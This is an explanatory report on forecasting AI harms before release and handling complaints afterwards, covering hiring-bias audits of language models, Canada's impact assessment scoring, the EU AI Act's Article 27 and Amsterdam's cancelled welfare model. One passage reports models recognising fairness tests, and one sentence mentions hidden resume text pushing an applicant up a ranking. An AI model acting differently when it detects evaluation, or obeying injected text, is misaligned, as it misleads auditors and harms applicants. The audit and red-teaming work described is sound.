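# Forecasting the harms of AI systems before release, and handling complaints after it

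## What harm forecasting and grievance channels are, and where they come from

Harm forecasting means trying to predict, before an AI system goes into use, which harms it may cause, to whom and how often. A grievance channel is a way for people to report harm once the system is running and ask for an answer or a remedy. Companies, regulators and courts run such channels, which most people know as complaints procedures. The two belong together because forecasts are always incomplete. Some harms depend on who uses a system and in what setting, and nobody can observe these harms until people start using it.

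A software company might build a tool that ranks job applicants. The company is the developer, which EU law calls the "provider". It builds the tool around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text and can read a résumé and write an assessment of it. An employer, the deployer, buys the tool, connects it to its job adverts and decides how far down the list a recruiter will read. The applicants are affected people, meaning anyone whom the system's output or operation can harm, whether or not they use it. Applicants usually never see the ranking and may not know it exists.

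### Harm, risk, impact and remedy

Harm is damage to a person, a group or the environment. Risk is about harm that has not happened yet. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012) gives severity much more weight than probability. Severity there depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how fully they can be restored to their previous situation.

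Suppose the ranking tool slightly misjudges many applicants and also shuts out nearly everyone with a speech impairment. A forecaster who multiplies probability by severity might put the slight misjudgments at the top of the list, while one following the UN approach could put the exclusion first, even though it is much rarer.

An impact is an effect that a system has on people or their surroundings. The UN says an adverse human rights impact occurs when an action removes or reduces someone's ability to enjoy their rights. It calls the impact "potential" before it happens and "actual" afterwards. Forecasting deals with potential impacts, and grievance channels deal mostly with actual ones. A remedy is anything that puts a harm right, and the UN's examples include apologies, compensation, fines and guarantees that the harm will not recur. For a rejected job applicant, a remedy could mean having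 a person review the application. It could also mean correcting the tool, which helps the next applicant but does little for the person who complained, because the job has probably been filled.

### What a developer can predict and test

The obvious harm to predict is that a model will give one group lower scores. Economists have sent employers thousands of matched job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In one US experiment at 108 big companies, the reply rate within the same employer was 1.6 percentage points higher for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones. A model that learned from human writing might well copy this pattern.

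Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a version of this experiment on fourteen language models. They built pairs of fictitious candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender but different names. They gave the model each candidate's details with a real job advert and asked it to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names by up to 3.01 points, though two did so only weakly, and four showed no clear gap. A forecast of the familiar bias towards White-sounding names would have been correct only for the 2023 model.

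The result also depends on what the tester asks for. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary for every version. The male versions got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and recruiter role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whereas most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women for interviews. Some of the salary gap comes from wording, because the male versions also carried descriptions such as "technical lead" where the female ones had "people manager". When the descriptions were the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate, but less consistently. They did so in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter and in only one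 of four acting as a senior expert.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five current models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a difference that survived correction for multiple testing. The candidate at the top of the input list gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking, an effect at least comparable to any demographic one they measured, so a tester of a ranking tool who always lists one group first will mistake list order for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran put identical applications side by side under different names, the models tied them every time and, when asked later, nearly always identified the exercise as a fairness test. These ties are not evidence of how a model treats applicants who differ. The study used names as its only signal and twelve basic profiles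 in each field, so small gaps, or gaps that other cues trigger, could still exist.

Some causes of harm are outside the developer's control. When a model scores job candidates, for example, employers write the adverts, and the developer cannot test adverts that have not been written yet. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports experiments that varied the wording of job adverts given to six models that anyone can download. Adverts full of assertive, "agentic" language lowered the scores of female candidates, and adverts with coded exclusionary language lowered those of non-White candidates. The main driver was an explicit label stating the candidate's group, so the effect may be weaker when a résumé only hints at it.

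Someone has to keep monitoring AI systems after release because their biases can change between models. Across OpenAI's models, Gao and colleagues measured a gap of 2.12 points in favour of White-sounding names in 2023, 0.61 points in favour of Black-sounding names in 2024, and no clear gap in 2026. A test result applies only to the model and instructions tested. If the developer replaces the model in an employer's tool, the old result may no longer hold, even though the tool's name is the same.

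### What only an applicant can report

In 2024, D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who had worked several tax seasons for the software company Intuit, applied for a promotion there. She had to record a video interview on a platform from HireVue, which sells hiring assessments. According to *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), which the civil liberties group ACLU brought on her behalf, parts of the spoken material had no subtitles and Intuit did not provide the human captioning she had requested. The feedback after her rejection included advice to "practice active listening".

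Both companies reject the complaint. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive, a trade news site, that Intuit had not used any HireVue AI-based assessment in this case, and Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. Even if HireVue is right and no AI scored the interview, missing subtitles would still have put a Deaf applicant at a disadvantage. Testing the scoring model would not have revealed this problem, which someone noticed only by sitting through the interview.

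Applicants also cannot always tell whether a person read their application. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit over widely used hiring software, the plaintiff, Derek Mobley, says he applied for a job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., according to court documents reported by KEYT, a Californian television station. The timing suggests that no person read the application but does not prove it, and Workday maintains that its technology makes no hiring decisions.

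More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case against Workday, which the court will hear in March 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the filings, Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI scored most of them. Workday also says that applicants describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. These are one side's arguments, but they point to a real limit of complaints. A rejected applicant can report what happened and when, but rarely why, and the developer and the employer hold the records that could settle that question.

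### Social harm and ecological harm

Social harms include discrimination in hiring, the wrongful loss of a welfare benefit, psychological harm from conversations with a chatbot, and damage to public information, as when fabricated news crowds out accurate reporting before an election. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) uses Kate Crawford's distinction between harms of allocation, where a system distributes opportunities or resources unfairly, and harms of representation, where it depicts a group in a stereotyped way. The ranking tool can cause both, by placing a qualified applicant too low and by describing women as warm and men as decisive. Crawford regards allocation harms as immediate and easy to count. Representation harms are slow and diffuse, so they are harder to forecast and to complain about.

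Ranking job applicants also causes ecological harm, because every ranking uses electricity and the data centre may use water for cooling. The people harmed may live next to the data centre or the power station or, in the case of greenhouse gases, anywhere in the world, and most of them will never have applied for the job. The damage is the same whether or not the ranking is fair, so testing with paired résumés cannot measure it. The forecaster instead has to estimate the electricity, water and emissions for each ranking and multiply them by the number of rankings.

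EU law covers harm to both people and the environment. The first article of the AI Act, as reproduced in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, lists environmental protection alongside health, safety and fundamental rights. Some researchers also study both kinds of harm together. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, which began in May 2023, has pilot projects on a chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence and on the social and environmental effects of data centres.

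### Where the parts come from

Harm forecasting and grievance channels both predate AI. Impact assessment grew out of environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the environmental effects of a major project, such as a dam or a highway, while they can still change their minds about going ahead. Specialists in human rights, privacy and data protection took up similar methods, and Ashar and colleagues place algorithmic impact assessment in that tradition.

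Red teaming is the organised attempt to make a system misbehave so that its flaws can be fixed. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, kept the colours in its Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began sending independent teams to attack its own classified computer systems, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work. AI developers took up the practice on a large scale after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

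Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming became narrower when it was applied to AI. Red teams used to question the assumptions behind a plan, but AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a finished model. An AI red team testing the ranking tool might check whether hidden text in a résumé can push an applicant to the top. A red team in the older sense would also ask whether the employer should rank people at all, and what happens to applicants ranked too low for the recruiter to read.

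Modern company grievance mechanisms take their form largely from the non-binding United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The Principles' commentary states that even a company with the best policies may cause harm it did not foresee. It defines a grievance broadly, as a perceived injustice that offends someone's sense of what they are entitled to. That sense may rest on law, a promise or ordinary ideas of fairness, so a rejected applicant can complain without a legal case.

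Under the Principles a company's own channel has two jobs. It should put individual harms right early, before they grow, and it should help the company find problems it did not know about, partly through patterns across many complaints. Shift, an organisation that publishes guidance on the Principles, describes such channels as possible early warning systems, and cautions that existing hotlines and web forms may not capture every kind of harm. (The Principles also set criteria for a good mechanism, accessibility among them.)

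The practice of reading many small reports together comes from medicine and aviation. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964 so that doctors could report suspected side effects of drugs. Vaccine side-effect reporting follows the same principle. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. The system grew out of a 1974 crash in which an airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington. Some weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident, but that airline had warned only its own pilots.

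### From forecast to revised forecast

The parts are supposed to form a loop. The developer of the ranking tool might forecast that it will mark down people with gaps in their work history, many of whom have been ill or have cared for children. The developer tests this with pairs of résumés that differ only in the gap. Someone then decides whether to release the tool, release it with limits, or hold it back until the problem is fixed. Once employers are using it, complaints reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a video stage that Deaf applicants cannot follow. Monitoring tracks whether the share of each group that reaches an interview is changing over time. The developer uses both to revise the forecast, which leads to new tests and possibly a different release decision.

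The EU requires a version of this by law for high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 9* page describes risk management as a continuous process throughout the system's life, with regular review. The developer has to identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. Later, it also has to evaluate any further risks that appear in data from post-market monitoring, which is the developer's continuing collection and review of evidence on how the released system performs.

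Any part of the loop can fail, and there is little evidence on whether each part finds real harms or whether anything changes when it does. Ashar and colleagues noted how little research there is on whether impact assessments work at scale. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless someone tracks the findings, fixes the faults and checks the fixes. A 2020 United Nations report to the Human Rights Council concluded that few non-state grievance mechanisms were doing what the Guiding Principles had envisaged. In a small example from D.K.'s account, D.K. had warned the head of Intuit's accessibility team the year before the interview that the video platform might exclude disabled applicants. D.K. was told the team would look into it, but never heard of any action that followed.

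## Impact assessments required before an AI system is used

Some governments require an impact assessment before an AI system is used. The organisation that wants to use the system writes the assessment, describing what the system does, whom it could harm and what the organisation will do about those harms. Canada has required these assessments for federal decision systems since April 2020, and uses the answers to decide how much outside review and human control each project needs. The EU has passed its own rule but has postponed it to December 2027.

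### The steps, in a Canadian hiring pilot

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which writes management rules for the rest of the federal government, wanted to try Knockri's interview tool on about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs. Candidates record spoken answers, and the software transcribes them and scores each one by how many work behaviours from a prepared list it describes. The officials' full answers to the impact assessment are public in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*.

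An assessor first has to determine whether the rule covers the system. Canada's rule covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, even if an official makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists résumé-screening tools as an example. The rule covers pilots that affect real people, but not laboratory experiments. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the tax agency or the armed forces.

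The next step is to identify the affected people, who in the hiring pilot were the candidates. The officials answered that candidates were not particularly vulnerable and that the tool would not create or worsen barriers for people with disabilities. They had consulted several government offices, academics and international organisations, but recorded no consultation with candidates on the form.

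The officials then rated the effect of the hiring decision on rights, equality and dignity, health, economic interests, and the environment, and chose "little to no impact" all five times. They justified the economic rating by arguing that the number of vacancies stays the same however an employer selects people, and that many candidates probably have jobs already. This is true of the candidates as a group, but it leaves out the person who misses out on a job because of a wrong score. The officials also had to say how long the effects would last and whether they were reversible. The form had no separate question about how likely each harm was.

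The pilot included some substantive measures to mitigate the harms. A human resources adviser would review every candidate regardless of score, and candidates could ask for an in-person assessment instead or challenge the result. The team also planned to compare the software's scores with human ratings and to look for gaps between demographic groups "where technically feasible".

Departments fill in the form at the start of design and again before launch, and post the second version on a public website in English and French. Who must approve a system depends on its score. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments must also review the form on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

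### How Canada scores a system

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Most of the risk points come from questions about the system's data (up to 55) and its impact on people (up to 52). The rest come from questions about the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

The risk points make up the raw score. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), it may deduct 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels, each with its own duties. The table lists the main duties from the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

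| Duty | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice to affected people | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with any refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
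| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person decides | A person decides |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with checks that staff took them |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Some duties apply at every level. Departments must consult their lawyers, test for bias before launch, monitor results and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

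The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The government's November 2024 draft of the changes, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, proposed extending the notice to Level I and requiring departments to record and act on complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system. The second proposal would connect the forecast of harms to the handling of complaints. The draft still required a person to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV.

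### What the scoring rewards

Suppose a system has 98 risk points out of 169, or 58%, which puts it in Level III. If the department has also earned 62 mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the system's score, which falls to 83.3 points, or 49.3%, and moves the system to Level II. Under the duties in the table, the department then no longer needs its head's approval or a person to make the final decision, even though the harm to someone the system wrongly refuses is as serious as before.

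A department gets the full deduction if it has at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, and no deduction if it has fewer. The deduction matters only for systems just above a boundary, with raw scores of roughly 26% to 29%, 51% to 58% or 76% to 88%. Officials therefore have a strong reason to look for a few more points if their project is in one of those ranges, but almost none otherwise.

The hiring pilot was in the lowest of those ranges. It used an older version of the form, which had maximums of 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation, according to an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The raw risk score was 33, or 26%, which is Level II. The officials needed 36.8 mitigation points to get the deduction and had 37, so their score dropped to 28, or 22%, which is Level I. With one fewer mitigation point, the Secretariat would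 have had to commission an outside review and post a notice.

Of the 37 points, 24 came from questions about procedure, such as whether the system keeps an audit trail and whether someone logs each change to the model. An audit trail helps a rejected candidate contest a score, but it does little to prevent a wrong one. Most answers are also just yes or no, so a poor process earns the same credit as a good one.

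The deduction can be defended because it gives departments a reason to build safeguards early, when changes are easier to make, and it often leaves a system's impact level unchanged. An AI assistant for staff who clear a backlog of pay cases went from 54 points to 46 but stayed in Level II, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*. The hiring pilot had more human review than Level I requires, but the Secretariat chose to add that review, and another department with the same score could leave it out.

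The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs officials who do not know the answer to a question to pick the option with the lowest score. This is strict for mitigation questions, since they get no credit. But for risk questions, a department that has not looked into a danger scores the same as one that has looked and found nothing.

Some answers are odd. On the hiring form, the answer to whether the system uses personal information as input is "No", which scores zero points, yet the input is recordings of candidates' voices. Further down, the same form describes a privacy assessment covering those recordings, and the Secretariat later published a *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* for the tool. On the pay-backlog form, officials chose "moderate impact" on health and well-being because they expected staff to be less stressed, so a benefit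 raised the risk score. The public can see both answers because Canada publishes the forms.

The assessment barely covers ecological harm. Its question is about the decision's effect on an ecosystem, which excludes the electricity and water that the software uses. The hiring team assumed little to no impact. The pay team chose the same rating and gave "N/A" as its explanation.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

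Article 27 of the EU's AI Act makes the deployer responsible for the impact assessment, since the deployer knows where the system will be used and on whom. The duty applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. For the first two groups, it covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, education and welfare benefits, but not critical infrastructure such as the power supply.

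A city government that ranks job applicants with AI would therefore have to do the assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses the same tool on its own applicants would not.

The deployer has to set out six things before first use:

1. the processes in which it will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. the kinds of people and groups that the use is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the developer has disclosed about the system;
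5. how people will oversee the system;
6. what it will do if the harm happens, including who is responsible inside the organisation and how people can complain.

The sixth element requires the deployer to plan its complaint procedure while it is still forecasting harms. Article 27 does not set a quality standard for the procedure, a deadline for replies or a requirement to offer a remedy, so a deployer could arguably comply by listing only an email address for complaints.

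The assessment has no score or levels, which removes the incentive to collect points but also means that no answer automatically triggers a stricter duty. The deployer sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The deployer does not have to wait for approval. Public bodies must also put a summary of the findings in an EU database, where police and migration authorities use a section closed to the public. A deployer may reuse an earlier assessment in a similar case, or rely on one from the developer, but must update it when the facts change. If a data protection assessment already covers some of the required content, the new assessment only has to add the rest.

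Article 27 does not require deployers to consult the people they list under the third element. The Act's preamble only suggests involving those people's representatives where appropriate.

The EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire template and an automated tool to make it easier to complete. It had not published the template when the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk rules. If the template consists mostly of tick boxes, the EU could end up with forms much like the hiring pilot's, without Canada's practice of publishing them in full.

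### The Digital Omnibus delay

Article 27 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and older guides still give that date. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Article 27 concerns only listed uses, so it applies from 2 December 2027.

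The Commission argued that companies could not reasonably comply yet. The technical standards that spell out the Act's requirements were late, and so were official guidance and the appointment of national authorities. Companies would have had to spend money guessing what the law required.

This is a decent argument for delaying the developers' duties, which depend heavily on standards. It is weaker for Article 27, because a welfare office can describe whom its system will affect and how they can complain without a technical standard. But the office does need the developer's information about risks, and the developers' duty to supply it starts on the same delayed date.

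Rights groups objected before the Commission had even published its proposal. In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions called on it to stop the wider package, which they saw as a historic rollback of digital rights. Their complaint about the delay is that people go on facing high-risk systems without the promised protection. The delay also has a longer tail than the dates suggest. The Act mostly exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so each extra month lets more systems in under the old rules. (Public authorities must bring such systems into line eventually, but they have until 2030.)

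### Two voluntary methods

In November 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing AI systems. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Users first study the context to see whether the system needs a full assessment. Then they engage with the people it may affect, assess the risks and draw up a mitigation plan, and they repeat the work as the system changes. HUDERIA handles severity more carefully than the Canadian form. Assessors weigh severity using the same factors as the UN's guidance for companies, and they judge probability separately.

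Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42005 in May 2025 for organisations in general, including companies. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who should take part and how to record the system's intended uses, foreseeable misuse, data, benefits and harms. It is useful for companies that want to fit the assessment into their existing management routines. It sets no limit on acceptable harm, and a company can follow it without publishing anything.

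HUDERIA gives affected people a larger role than the ISO standard does, but the ISO standard is probably easier for a company to adopt. Neither can force an organisation to drop a system that does badly.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, distinguish the harms people suffer from impacts, which are what an organisation has agreed to measure in place of those harms. For a tool that ranks applicants, the impact might be the gap in average scores between men and women, while the harm might be a year of unexplained rejections. Experts, companies and regulators decide together which impacts count. If the people harmed have no part in that decision, an organisation can manage every impact on its list and still hurt them. Metcalf and colleagues want a body outside the organisation that can question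 the assessment and demand changes.

Selbst (2021) argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that only the developer knows the system well enough to assess it, so any rule has to leave the firm a good deal of discretion. Firms will use that discretion to serve their own interests. They may avoid writing down anything that could help a plaintiff, or reduce a question about harm to a compliance routine that staff can finish quickly. New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools has a similar weakness, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them.

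The Canadian government sets the questions, so a department cannot leave economic interests or disability off the form. But the hiring pilot suggests that control over the answers matters nearly as much as control over the questions. The officials concluded that choosing who gets a job had little effect on economic interests. They probably did not lack expertise, since they worked for the same Secretariat that maintains the questionnaire and oversees compliance with it.

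Selbst instead replies that even if an assessment fails to make a firm change its system, it still records what the firm considered and why, and lawmakers can learn what to regulate from many such records. This argument seems right for mechanisms like Canada's, where anyone can read the forms, but much less convincing where the document stays with the company or the regulator.

### Whether assessments change decisions

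There is not much evidence that impact assessments change how companies see the risks of their AI systems. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, had 38 university students fill in assessments of generative AI systems, and found early signs that the exercise changed how the students saw the risks. Students in a classroom don't face a budget, a deadline or a boss who wants the product released, so this is weak evidence about companies.

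Environmental law has used impact assessments for longer. In 1989 the US Supreme Court held that the National Environmental Policy Act does not stop agencies from pursuing a harmful project once they have studied its effects. Article 27 of the EU AI Act is similar. Canada's rule goes further by requiring outside experts and a human decision-maker for systems with high scores, but it does not forbid any system outright.

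Published assessments can help people who had no part in preparing them. *AI Governance on the Ground*, a 2024 World Privacy Forum report on the Canadian process, draws on an interview with an immigration and refugee lawyer. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the lawyer reads the assessments to find out which algorithmic systems the immigration agency uses and how they affect clients' cases. This help comes after the government has decided to run the system, and it depends on timely publication. In the Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, officials listed the timing of release among the problems.

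### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did most of what advocates of impact assessment recommend when it developed an AI system for welfare, and then cancelled the system. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe the case in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

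Caseworkers in Amsterdam select welfare applications for investigation when they suspect an error or fraud. The city hoped that a model called Smart Check would select applications better, so that investigators would bother fewer people who had done nothing wrong and treat groups more equally. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as past benefits and assets. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each fact adds to the score.

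Leaving out nationality did not remove the bias. When the team tested the model, it wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones, and the gap was larger for people from outside the West. The model had learned from past investigations, which reflected caseworkers' suspicions. Other facts about an applicant can also stand in for nationality. The team reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others, until the gaps in the test results had nearly closed.

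The city also took the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council opposed it. The Netherlands was still dealing with a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, many of them from migrant families, and members did not want another system that treated people who ask for help as suspects from the start. They objected to building the model at all, so improving its bias score could not resolve their objection. The city heard the objection but went ahead with a pilot.

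In the spring of 2023 the city ran Smart Check on real applications for about three months. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction, and now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The correction had worked on old cases but not on new applicants. Smart Check also flagged more people than the caseworkers did, and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating.

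The alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project in November 2023. The assessment work deserves some of the credit, since the city had decided in advance what the model had to achieve and measured whether it did. But the bias tests before launch had come out well and the system seemed ready, and only its use on live applicants showed that it was not. The council had advised against the system before any of them applied. Amsterdam went back to letting caseworkers choose whom to investigate.

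## Imagining harms with scenarios, affected people and language models

Someone has to think of a harm before anyone can test for it. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council and the developers of Smart Check looked at the same model and worried about different harms. The law requires many deployers to list likely harms but doesn't specify how to find them.

Three common ways to anticipate harms are to ask people who might be affected to write or discuss scenarios, to have a language model generate harms, and to search records of past incidents for ones involving products similar to the planned one. Many tools combine these methods. The researchers who built the recent tools measured how varied the imagined harms were, how relevant they seemed, or whether users found the tool helpful. They did not check whether the harms later occurred.

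### Building a scenario

In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues built their scenarios from seven parts. The table fills in the same parts for a hospital that uses the applicant-ranking tool to hire nurses.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability | The tool scores each résumé against the job advert and ranks the applicants |
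| User | A recruiter with one afternoon to choose whom to interview |
| Person affected | An experienced nurse who trained abroad |
| Context | 300 people apply, and the recruiter reads the top 25 résumés |
| Benefit | Applicants hear back within a week instead of a month |
| Harm | The nurse gets no interview and never learns why |
| Path to failure | The model does not recognise the foreign name of the nurse's qualification, gives a low score and ranks the nurse 80th, and the recruiter never gets that far |

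The path to failure is probably the most useful part, because each step in it suggests a test or a safeguard. The developer can compare résumés that differ only in the name of the qualification. The hospital can have the recruiter also read a random sample of résumés from further down the list. A general statement such as "The tool may be biased against foreigners" describes much the same harm but doesn't suggest what to check.

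Changing one part of a scenario produces a new one. If the recruiter reads all 300 résumés, the low score does much less damage. If the nurse is Deaf and the context includes a video interview, the harm may resemble what D.K. reported at Intuit, and the ranking model may not be the cause. Zhao and colleagues had a language model produce ten variations for each of 38 health products by changing the user, the setting and the patient.

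### Asking people

The hospital could ask nurses to fill in the blank template, because they know things the developer doesn't, such as which qualifications have confusing names. Kimon Kieslich and colleagues used this kind of scenario writing on a large scale to study how generative AI might affect the news.

Stories that people write themselves are harder to analyse because they tend to combine several harms. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, wanted to ask about one harm at a time, so they used stories written by GPT-4 for their survey. Separating the harms makes the survey clearer, but real cases often involve several at once. For example, a nurse whom the tool keeps rejecting may lose income, become depressed and stop applying.

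Participants in that survey read stories about ten harms from AI in the media, set in the United States five years ahead, and suggested who should do what to prevent each one. The researchers merged duplicates and dropped ideas that could not become policy, which left 228 proposals. A second group rated these for agreement and priority. The survey therefore shows what people want done about harms that the researchers had already selected, but it did not test whether laypeople find harms that experts miss.

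In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) asked 251 students at two European universities to connect harms to their causes. The students read short scenarios about a biased AI system in medical diagnosis or hiring. The bias in each scenario came from one of five sources, such as training data that leaves out part of the population. For each scenario, the students could choose up to two harms from a fixed list for one party, such as the applicant, the developer or the company. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

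In the hiring scenarios, 58% of respondents chose lost opportunity as a harm to the applicant when the training data was unrepresentative, and 72% did when the test data was. Missing out on a job is plainly a lost opportunity, so the answers about applicants as a social group are more informative. For the group, 47% chose stereotyping and 37% chose erasure when the training data was unrepresentative. When the test data was unrepresentative, 56% chose "reifying categories", which means treating a social category as if it were fixed by nature.

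However, the evidence that different biases lead people to expect different harms is weak. Each scenario received only about 16 answers. The researchers compared the biases for eight combinations of field and party, and found a difference at the usual 5% significance level for only one, patients as a social group. Four more met the researchers' looser exploratory level of 10%. Some students also picked "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios without any violence. Tantalaki and colleagues describe the results as perceptions, and want future studies to recruit people who hold the roles in the scenarios.

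A fixed list makes answers easy to compare, but nobody can choose a harm that isn't on it. The ECHO team left out harms to society as a whole because these are hard to trace to one decision by a developer. That category includes environmental damage in the classification they used, so the students couldn't choose it.

### Having a language model suggest harms

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes two early tools that used language models to suggest harms to developers, AHA! (2023) and Farsight (2024). AHA! starts from a planned use of an AI system and generates examples of harm for each group of people involved. While a developer writes a prompt (the instructions for a language model), Farsight finds incident reports with similar text. It also generates possible uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can explore and edit. For example, a developer who asks a model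 to score résumés might see a report about a biased hiring system.

Zhao and colleagues worry that developers who get a finished list of harms will stop thinking for themselves. They prefer to have a model write a story and let people work out the harms from it. In one of their stories, a health app labels a construction worker as high risk for diabetes because it counts few steps. The worker explains that the job is strenuous, but the doctor trusts the app and orders unnecessary tests.

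To test the idea, they divided 45 people, most with technical backgrounds, into three equal groups. Everyone attended a short tutorial, then described at least two good and two bad uses of a health AI product. The first group did this straight after the tutorial. Before doing so, the second group read one story about a benefit and one about a harm, and the third joined an online discussion of such stories with AI characters playing a moderator and experts.

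The researchers sorted the harms into 17 types. In the first group, just three types made up 79.1% of the answers: worse health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy. To measure variety, they used Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers of type i. H is 0 if all answers are of one type and about 4.1 if they are spread evenly over all 17. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally common types that would produce the same H, which is easier to picture. The table shows both figures and the results of a second experiment in which a language model played the participants.

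| Group | People (15 per group) | Simulated participants (50 per group) |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | 2.33 (about 5 types) | 1.84 (about 4 types) |
| Stories only | 2.93 (about 8 types) | 2.21 (about 5 types) |
| Stories and discussion | 3.70 (about 13 types) | 3.16 (about 9 types) |

The results from human participants suggest that stories lead people to mention a wider range of harms, and that discussion widens the range further. But the discussion group also had longer sessions (45 to 55 minutes, compared with 30 to 45 for the group without stories), and the two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately.

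A more varied list of harms is not necessarily a better one, because an irrelevant harm raises the variety score as much as a relevant one. The examples that Zhao and colleagues quote from the storytelling participants include a biased recruiting system and deepfake pornography, although the three products in the study monitored stress from facial video, watched over people with dementia and estimated carbohydrates from photos of meals.

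### Anchoring and simulated participants

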